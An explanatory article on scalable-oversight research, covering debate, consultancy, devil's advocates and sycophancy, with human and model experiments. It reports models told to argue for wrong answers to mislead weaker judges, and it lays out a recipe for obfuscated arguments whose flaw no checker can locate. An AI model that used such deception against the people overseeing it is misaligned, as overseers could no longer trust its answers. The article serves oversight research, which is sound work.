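# Deliberately stubborn agents as stress tests in AI oversight

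## What an agent assigned to a fixed position can test

In AI oversight research, a deliberately stubborn agent is a person or model that must keep to a position assigned by the experimenter. It may have to defend one answer to a question, object to whatever answer is proposed, or always give wrong advice. Another participant, the judge, hears the arguments and gives a verdict on a question whose right answer the experimenter knows. If the position is assigned at random, so that the agent is on the right side about as often as the wrong one, the experimenter can use the verdicts to measure how far the judge follows the evidence and how far it follows whoever is talking. With an adviser that is always wrong, the experimenter can measure only how often the judge accepts a wrong answer.

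Interest in such agents comes from the difficulty of judging a language model's work. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their outputs, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and these ratings are only as good as the raters' ability to tell good work from bad. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that if raters cannot separate true answers from false ones, training rewards answers that merely sound true. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), the errors that survive such training are concentrated among the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Researchers use the term scalable oversight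 for the general problem of having a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answers.

### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a rival model do the checking. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only one line of argument, down to a point where one side has no useful reply left, rather than every merit of both places.

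The proposal has a mathematical counterpart. Suppose the judge is a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one agent gives it a solution to check, it can settle any problem in the class NP. If two agents debate before it and both play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. The practical case for debate depends on a premise they regard as empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they worry that it might fail where the judge already believes the lie.

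This proposal doesn't require either agent to be stubborn. Both may pick the same answer, and the hope was that training would make both honest. In the experiments, however, one agent was assigned to be honest and the other to lie, because two people free to choose might both tell the truth and leave nothing to test. If the honest agent beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent trained to win should learn it. But an experiment can only test some of the possible liars.

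Their own small test used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. Experimenters use this information asymmetry as a stand-in for the superior ability of future models. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With debaters choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could adapt its claim. Holding the liar to one position made lying harder here, so a test with fixed positions may understate what a more flexible deceiver could do.

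Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for later debate experiments. A single consultant argues for one answer while the judge questions it, and a coin flip decides whether that answer is the right one. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the judge has only one expert, cannot trust it, and hears nobody contradict it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it would itself have given. Judges have mostly done better with debate than with standard consultancy, but standard consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observed in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this result amounts to finding that judges do better when they hear both sides of an argument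 than when they hear only one side, which is wrong half the time.

### Four ways to be stubborn

The oldest of these roles is the devil's advocate, a group member whose job is to oppose the prevailing opinion. If a group leans toward the right answer in 70% of cases, its devil's advocate defends a wrong answer in those cases. Because the advocate always argues against what the group already thinks, an experimenter who sees the advocate fail to persuade the group cannot immediately tell whether the group followed the evidence or its prior belief.

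A critic comments on someone else's answer, and a red team attacks a plan or system to find its weak points. A stubborn version of either must object even when it can find nothing wrong. Giving it a mix of right and wrong answers tests whether the judge can tell a sound objection from an invented one. A critic that may also agree gives the judge more information, because its lack of objection is some evidence that the answer is right.

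An assigned debater argues against an opponent for whichever side the experimenter gives it, while an always-wrong adviser has no opponent and is always given a wrong answer to defend. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) tested an always-wrong adviser on 198 difficult science questions. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer and told it to argue for a wrong one. The judge was a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told about the instruction. It accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, the count rose to 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are low, but a judge that rejected every answer would have scored zero, so the test also needs cases in which the adviser defends the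 right answer.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts the advocate's answer when it is right, and *b* the chance that the judge accepts it when it is wrong (the judge's false positive rate). The difference, *a* − *b*, measures truth-tracking. The judge is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so if the advocate defends the right answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2, or 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2. Accuracy under even assignment therefore carries the same information as truth-tracking. It does not measure how readily the judge agrees in general; the average acceptance rate, (*a* + *b*)/2, does.

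A trusting judge might have *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.60, and a guarded judge *a* = 0.65 and *b* = 0.35. Both have a truth-tracking score of 0.30 and are right 65% of the time, but the trusting judge accepts 75% of what it is told and the guarded judge 50%. Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that would distinguish them, based on how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. It is the logarithm of the judge's probability for the true answer when an agent defends it, minus the logarithm of its probability for the false answer when an agent defends that one. If the invented rates stand in for probabilities, the guarded judge scores about 0.62 and the trusting judge about 0.41. The trusting judge scores lower because the measure depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and its probabilities are closer in ratio.

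None of these figures isolates the advocate's effect. Measuring it requires a baseline in which the same judge, or a comparable one, answers the same questions without hearing an argument. Suppose this judge picks the right one of two answers with probability *p*. It would agree with the advocate's answer with probability *p* when that answer is right and 1 − *p* when it is wrong. In a balanced test, where the advocate defends right and wrong answers equally often, these average to one half whatever *p* is. Acceptance above 50% in such a test is therefore a sign of susceptibility, a pull toward the advocate's answer whether or not it is right.

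If both invented judges score 65% alone, the guarded judge's figures are the same as if it had ignored the arguments. The trusting judge has become 25 points more likely to accept right answers and 25 points more likely to accept wrong ones, so the arguments swayed it a great deal without helping it tell the two apart. If the guarded judge instead scores 50% alone, the arguments made it 15 points more likely to accept right answers and 15 points less likely to accept wrong ones, as good arguments should.

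*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models as judges of legal disputes, distinguishes two ways one advocate may outdo another: making a point its rival missed, or presenting its case more convincingly. A relevant new point should raise *a* more than *b*, while better presentation alone should raise both.

Real figures of this kind exist for people. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz with two options per question and a reward for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid to succeed or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the experimenters randomly told the persuader to push the right or the wrong option. The measures below are calculated from the accuracy reported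 in each condition.

| Quiz takers | Accept right answer (*a*) | Accept wrong answer (*b*) | Truth-tracking (*a* − *b*) | Accuracy | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (baseline) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 40.4 points | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 37.6% | 40.4 points | 70.2% | 57.8% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 37.5 points | 68.8% | 63.7% |

The persuaders moved people by 8 to 15 points in each direction, but accuracy averaged over both directions hardly changed. The exact tie between the baseline and the human persuaders deserves little weight, because Liu and colleagues also report compliance rates that should match the acceptance figures in a two-option quiz but are higher for right answers (85.1% with human persuaders, 88.6% with Claude). By those rates, the human persuaders raised accuracy by nearly five points. On either set of figures,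 people agreed with Claude more often than with the human persuaders but answered less accurately overall.

Language-model judges need a further baseline, because they can give different verdicts on the same case. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models with a series of challenges and first measured how often a verdict changed under trivial variations, such as asking again or adding a meaningless string of characters. The rates ranged from 2% to 9%. An experimenter who counts every changed verdict as persuasion will include some of this noise.

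### Why the advocate should not choose

The arithmetic above assumes that the position is unrelated to the truth and to the difficulty of the question. A model that picks its own side violates both assumptions. It is usually right, so a judge that accepts every answer can appear very accurate. Its errors tend to fall on hard questions, where the judge is also weakest. Kenton and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation for their finding that judges resisted wrong answers less well in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. In the assigned version, they ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each side. This strict counterbalancing makes each question contribute equally to *a* and to *b*, so difficulty cannot account for the difference between them.

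The experiments of Zhang and colleagues indicate the size of the problem. With the same two models and the same 198 science questions, they also let Sonnet choose its own answers. Haiku accepted 7 of the 47 wrong ones (14.9%) without revision, compared with 6.1% and 9.1% of the wrong answers Sonnet was told to defend. On a harder set of 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25.0% of its right ones. This could be negative truth-tracking, but it could equally be that Sonnet's right and wrong answers fell on different kinds of question, and this design cannot separate the two explanations.

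Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the gap on the science questions. A model may argue better for a wrong answer it reached itself than for one it was assigned despite having the right answer. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which human devil's advocates struggled to argue for what they did not believe and produced superficial objections. Kenton and colleagues likewise warn that developers had trained their consultants to be honest, which may have made them poor at arguing for false answers. A low *b* can therefore result from a weak advocate as well as a discerning judge. Random assignment keeps difficulty from confounding the measurement but makes the test somewhat less realistic, which is usually a good trade when measuring a judge.

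### A judge that never moves

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives way too easily. The term is usually defined as a tendency to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, a definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael described the familiar form, in which a model that is told it is wrong apologises and agrees that two plus two is five.

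Making a judge hold its ground, the obvious remedy, can also make it resist valid corrections. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) inserted suggested answers into factual questions and varied the source of the suggestion. Half the suggestions were wrong and half would have corrected a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus resisted most suggestions from either source, so its low rate with users, which makes it look much less sycophantic than Sonnet, partly reflects a general resistance to suggestions. In another of their tests, a user's false claim shifted answers by about as much when only a private grader would see the reply, which is evidence against the idea that the models were simply trying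 to please.

Training a model to resist can produce the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often a model dropped a right answer when a user merely doubted it, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant note. They then trained the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, it gave way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also became 49 to 54 points worse at using the notes, depending on who presented them. Training for both aims at once helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities did not both improve.

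A judge that never changes its verdict is only as accurate as its first guess. For this reason, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends that tests of sycophancy report both how often pushback corrects a model and how often it makes the model cave in. *Jagged Judges* similarly separates changes of verdict toward the known answer from changes away from it. Otherwise, a model that kept a wrong verdict through ten rounds of challenge would pass for a reliable judge.

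## Appointed devil's advocates and sincere dissenters in human groups

The term devil's advocate comes from the Catholic Church's procedure for naming saints. From 1587, one official had the job of arguing against each candidate, for instance by claiming that reported miracles were fraudulent. This gave the decision-makers, most of whom already favoured the candidate, opposing arguments to answer. The Church abolished the post in 1983. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). She adds that the Church later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called Mother Teresa a fraud of his own accord, to argue against her. The Church heard him and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

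The official objected because his job required it, while Hitchens believed what he was saying. Nemeth's experiments tested whether listeners respond differently to assigned and sincere dissent when the words are the same.

### One script, sincere or assigned

In the first experiment, begun in 1998, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated only by computer. They discussed a personal injury case and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering. They chose from eight bands, which rose in steps of $75,000 from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from pretesting that people would favour a low award, and every participant initially favoured an award below $150,000.

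Participants received pre-programmed messages that they believed came from one another. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two of the others agreed with her. In one condition, the remaining member, B, agreed as well. In another, B sincerely favoured high compensation. In the third, B argued for high compensation because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both conditions with dissent.

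Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers coded whether each thought was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read, and whether it supported her position or considered both sides. Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. Compared with them, participants who had faced the appointed advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, which psychologists call bolstering. Nemeth concluded that appointing an advocate has the opposite effect to the one intended.

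That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The bolstering result comes from comparing an appointed advocate with a sincere dissenter, but a manager with a unanimous team usually has to choose between an appointed advocate and no dissent at all. The measure also does not assess accuracy, since there is no correct award for pain and suffering. Someone who lists more reasons for a low award after hearing the case for a high one may be rationalising, or may have considered the objection and answered it.

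Participants in this first experiment did not know what the advocate really believed, so Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied that knowledge in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, again by computer, and one member was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments in every group. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she had been asked to play devil's advocate, and the group knew that she agreed with her arguments, knew that she disagreed with them, or did not know her views. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality of the solutions.

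The sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three appointed advocates. Nemeth and her colleagues found no significant difference among the advocates on any measure. Even an advocate whom everyone knew believed her own case did no better than one known to be arguing against her real opinion.

### Why an assigned position might count for less

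An obvious explanation is that listeners discount a position they know was assigned. This is sensible up to a point, because when a colleague who has seen the same facts sincerely disagrees, her disagreement is itself some evidence that the group has missed something. An appointed advocate would have objected whatever the facts were, so a listener can learn only from the arguments in the objection.

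But by this reasoning, the advocate who was known to believe her case should have been as effective as the sincere dissenter, because the group knew she disagreed and read the same arguments. If the result is right, listeners discounted her views more than the evidence warranted, and they did so because she had been asked to play a part.

Nemeth has explained the effect in more than one way. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she attributed the power of dissent to the dissenter believing something very different from the listener. This doesn't fit her own experiment well, because one of the appointed advocates also held the dissenting view. Her essay in Spirituality & Health gives an account that fits better. Listeners engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they cannot hope to change that person's mind,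 and someone told to object does not show the courage of a volunteer. Both ideas predict the same result, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

Because the words were scripted, the effect came from the listeners and can't be explained by appointed advocates arguing worse. Appointed advocates may well argue worse when they have to find their own words. A later section discusses whether language models argue better for what they believe.

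The result of a stress test can therefore depend on what the experimenter tells the judge. A judge that knows an adviser was assigned its position may reject a wrong answer for that reason, without seeing what is wrong with the argument. It might then accept the same argument from an adviser it believes is sincere. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by not showing their judge the adviser's instructions.

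Nemeth does approve of one contrived form of dissent. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides to buy a stock, it requires its staff to spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then to defend their case under questioning. She told Schlitz that this was about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure could get. If she is right, working hard on an opposing case can partly make up for having been assigned it, but this is one example, and she does not compare the firm with others that skip the exercise.

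### Effects on search and commitment

Experiments with real disagreement are less controlled than scripted ones, but they show what dissent does when people argue in their own words. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. After finding out which option each person favoured, they formed some groups whose members all agreed and others with a majority and a minority. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group sought out information that supported the option it already favoured.

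Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. The researchers identified confidence as an important mediator, which suggests that real dissenters helped partly by making the group less sure of its preferred option. The result agrees with Nemeth's in a different population and with a more practical outcome, but that outcome doesn't measure accuracy. A balanced search is most useful to a group that starts with the wrong option.

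Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used much the same design to study escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Participants allocated money between two alternatives, first alone and then in groups of three over several decisions. Escalation fell in groups that had both a real difference of preference and an appointed advocate. This suggests that the two kinds of dissent can work together, perhaps because appointing an advocate gives an existing minority a chance to speak. Less escalation does not necessarily mean better decisions, and the researchers discussed whether the behaviour was rational.

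### Groups whose answer can be checked

Management research has been more favourable to the devil's advocate. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. In dialectical inquiry, someone criticises the plan and also argues for a full counter-proposal. The laboratory experiments, most of them with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, with practising managers, favoured dialectical inquiry.

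Charles Schwenk had already published a meta-analysis of this research in 1990. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) wrote that earlier studies had found both techniques improved group performance over approaches that rely on an expert and involve no conflict. In their own experiment, groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternative solutions to a case problem than groups using either dialectical inquiry or an expert, and chose a better recommendation. The number of alternatives measures how much the groups thought, while the quality of the recommendation comes closer to measuring accuracy, although a business case seldom has one demonstrably right answer.

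Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave groups a murder mystery with a correct answer, in which each member held clues that the others lacked. Such a task is called a hidden profile, because the best option becomes visible only when members pool what they know. Groups with an appointed devil's advocate reached better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely, but they also had more personal friction. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, explained that the advocates were told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently, which is a looser role than defending a fixed answer. The researchers did not observe how the advocates carried out these instructions, so the result cannot show which part of the role helped.

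Kasi's student thesis, *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context* (2018), found a similar trade-off among 148 people working in groups of four on a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. Appointing an advocate made the groups' solutions more accurate but lowered their reported cohesion. It had no significant effect on trust.

These results may seem to contradict Nemeth's more directly than they do. The management experiments mostly compare an appointed advocate with free discussion or an expert's advice, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. An appointed advocate could easily be better than no advocate but worse than a sincere dissenter. The studies also measured different outcomes. Nemeth, Schulz-Hardt and Greitemeyer measured thoughts, solutions, searches and investments, and none of their experiments shows that sincere dissent makes a group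 more likely to be right than appointed dissent does.

Sincere dissent can also improve a group's thinking more than its accuracy. In *The dissemination of critical unshared information*, another hidden-profile experiment, groups with a dissenting minority gave more consideration to information that only some members held, but the results only partly supported the prediction that they would make better decisions. Groups in which every member preferred a different option made better decisions than groups in which a single minority faced a majority.

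Hidden-profile tasks also favour dissenters, whether sincere or appointed. The information that everyone shares typically points to an inferior option, so a group's early consensus is likely to be wrong and almost anything that unsettles it tends to help. Even an advocate who was as likely to talk a group out of a right answer as a wrong one would look useful in these tasks.

### Language models in the role

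A language model can play devil's advocate so that no one in the group has to face the friction of dissenting. But it is openly playing a part, and based on Nemeth's findings, listeners would probably discount its arguments.

The largest recent test with a checkable answer is *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). Its 414 participants worked in groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each person saw four public and two private attributes of each candidate, and the best candidate was the one with the most attributes rated exceptional. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate.

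In two of the three conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat and could intervene by summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member or playing devil's advocate. After each message, it scored the three interventions from 0 to 100 for expected helpfulness, and the system sent the highest-scoring one if its score was above 70. The devil's advocate message proposed an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The model was not given the name of the best candidate. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate.

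| Condition (46 groups each) | Groups unanimous for the best candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitation | 15 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| Model messages each member privately | 26 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| Model messages the whole group | 26 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

The gain of 24 percentage points is large, but the estimate is imprecise. The odds of a correct decision were 2.69 times as high with either form of facilitation (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). It is unknown how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate, because Córdova and colleagues tested the three interventions as a package. Most participants in the facilitated groups received a devil's advocate message, but nearly all received a summary.

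The scoring rule also complicates the result, because it counts both a split vote and a unanimous mistake as failures. A facilitator that only helped people agree would therefore raise the score if some of the added agreement was on the right candidate. Facilitated groups did have more than four times the odds of voting unanimously for some candidate, right or wrong. The additional private facts in the groups that received public messages are better evidence of improved judgement. The increase in the groups that received private messages was not significant, but those groups were correct just as often.

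Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had earlier given a model the devil's advocate role by itself, in groups predicting risk. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* reports that the groups examined the information more carefully and that the advocate could improve their decisions under the right conditions.

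Dissent among AI advisers can also make people more sceptical without making them more accurate. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions about income, repeat offending and dating, then revised them after seeing those of a panel of AI models. People relied more on a panel of three when it was unanimous. When it was split, they more often kept initial answers that were correct, but they were also less willing to follow the majority when it was right. On the offending and dating questions, relying on a unanimous panel had made people more accurate.

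Other experiments with models as devil's advocates measured how people felt or how much they reconsidered. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member whose bonus the seniors appeared to control. OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the decision process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the outcome. Psychological safety, roughly how safe people feel speaking up, did not change significantly. The groups were choosing an employee to promote and a contract partner from options that involved a trade-off between stability and ambition, so their greater satisfaction is no evidence that they chose better.

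*Enacting Constructive Conflicts* tested a deliberately antagonistic agent on 45 design students who worked alone. The agent raised objections on behalf of people affected by a proposed city website. A second group of students instead read written steps for thinking through such conflicts, and a third only reviewed their own work. Students with the agent reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than the third group, even though they knew the objections were synthetic. Students with the written steps did too, which suggests that much of the benefit came from being made to consider objections at all. Unlike the written steps, the agent also led students to generate and discard more ideas. The experiment did not compare the agent with a sincere critic, and the design task had no correct answer against which to judge the students' work.

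There is some direct evidence that people discount a machine's contributions. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and AI agents worked toward a shared description, and people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI. This effect was smaller when agents made up a large share of the group. The study again measured agreement, not accuracy.

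Discounting objections in this way could do harm if a model speaks for a person who really does disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested such an arrangement with 96 people in 24 groups, again with three seniors and one junior. In one condition, the model posted its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also send it private objections, which it paraphrased and posted as if they were its own, so the seniors could not tell that anyone in the group disagreed. The model's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. Relaying the junior's objections led juniors to take part more, but left them feeling less satisfied and less safe.

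## Human debaters told to defend the wrong answer

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI ran debates in which the judge knew that one of the two debaters was defending a wrong answer, but not which one. Unlike Nemeth's participants, who knew which member of the group was playing a part, the judge could not discount a speaker for having an assigned role and had to identify the dishonest debater from the arguments.

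In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for debate rules under which an honest expert would reliably win. In each debate, one expert defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and was free to mislead. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

The team had first planned to compare judges' accuracy with and without a debate, but decided that the honest side had to win so consistently that everyone involved could see it. A small statistical advantage would not be enough. When the dishonest side kept winning, the team worked out which trick it was using and changed the rules. This works well for finding loopholes, but it produced worked examples rather than win rates. Later experiments measured the accuracy of human judges under controlled conditions.

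### Puzzles, judges and rules

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the debaters argue over whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the trapped air weighs almost nothing.) The team looked for questions that experts could answer with confidence but attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single argument would settle.

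At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and crowdworkers judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, so the researchers brought in very able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, which suggests that inattention was not the main problem. For later experiments, the team selected judges who could follow an argument but did not know the subject, choosing people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

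In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a different question. Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced a format that narrows the dispute. Both debaters state their case at the same time in two to four short claims, then object to parts of the other's case. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. The debate then moves to one of the challenged objections, and the process repeats. The judge decides the last and narrowest disagreement, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

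Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. To defend this total, the debater must make a false claim about part of the range, such as that there are five primes up to 10. Defending that claim requires another false one, such as that there are two primes between 5 and 10. A judge with no expertise can see that this last claim is false, because the only prime between 5 and 10 is 7.

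The format made ambiguous language a bigger problem, because a short claim out of context can often mean several things. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

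The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim, before the opponent knew which part of it would be attacked. The honest debater can ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then attack whichever step the answer makes false. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

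Researchers can save a copy of a language model but not of a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In the first, the debaters go back to the earlier round and replay the debate whenever an answer is surprising. In the second, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed claim answers the question.

A year later, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, set out the loopholes they had found and how they had closed them. Five of these were:

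| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that answered it |
|---|---|
| Avoided questions and steered attention away from weak points | The debate moves to one disputed point at a time, and the last one decides it |
| Made true claims that together suggested a false answer | Debaters may also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Used a phrase in two senses | Cross-examination of an earlier copy |
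| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Claimed 99.99% certainty where the honest figure was 98%, and so came closer to the outcome 98% of the time | Scores reward accurate probabilities instead of the number of wins |

### A flaw that neither debater can find

These rules help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate, which they called an obfuscated argument. Cross-examination can't reveal the flaw, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is either.

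The team had encountered an early case in a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both debaters. As the honest one, she reasoned that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest one, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

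Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for building such arguments. To defend a false answer F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong, since a true statement cannot imply a false one. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which claim to attack. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way, with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims and still only one is false, so any given claim is more than 99% likely to be true.

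A dishonest debater might make an argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary for the conclusion. One step is wrong, but every step looks plausible. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false but must point to a single step, and can only guess which one is wrong. In 99 debates out of 100, they pick a sound step. The judge examines it, correctly finds nothing wrong with it, and rules for the dishonest debater.

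The judge in this example is unbiased, isn't gullible and never misjudges a step. The verdict is wrong because the rules show the judge only one step, which is almost never the one that matters. A better judge would not prevent this failure, which differs from the one where a model in training learns to exploit a judge's mistakes.

A judge who instead refuses to trust any long argument will also reject honest ones. If an honest debater presents 100 sound steps, the opponent can say that there is a mistake somewhere but nobody can tell where, and an honest opponent says the same about an obfuscated argument. A judge who accepts an argument whenever the step chosen for checking passes will accept every honest argument and 99% of the obfuscated ones. That gives a truth-tracking score of one percentage point, compared with zero for a judge who rejects every long argument.

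Barnes and Christiano wrote that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They also wrote out parts of some honest arguments for comparison. Less than half of an argument already contained about 30 claims, and the debaters' largest disagreement over any of the final claims was between about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

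This is good evidence that a skilled debater can use the trick in ordinary language, not only in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about how often the trick would succeed, because the people who built the arguments knew what they were trying to show, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

The problem also undermined the theory behind debate. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate can, in theory, settle any problem in the class PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues had shown that adding cross-examination extends this to an even larger class. Both results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw in an argument. Without that assumption, Barnes and Christiano concluded, a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because many of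 its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to fail.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination, rather than find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. This repeats until a human can judge the last claim directly.

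The prover wins or loses points according to the size of the estimator's error. If the estimator gave the last claim a 70% chance and the prover called this too low, the prover gains 0.30 if the human finds the claim true and loses 0.70 if the human finds it false. In earlier rounds, the rules compare the estimator's new probabilities with its previous one for the same claim, so the estimator can't change its position without risking a penalty. The prover also gets a bonus at the start that depends on how much the estimator agrees with the prover's answer.

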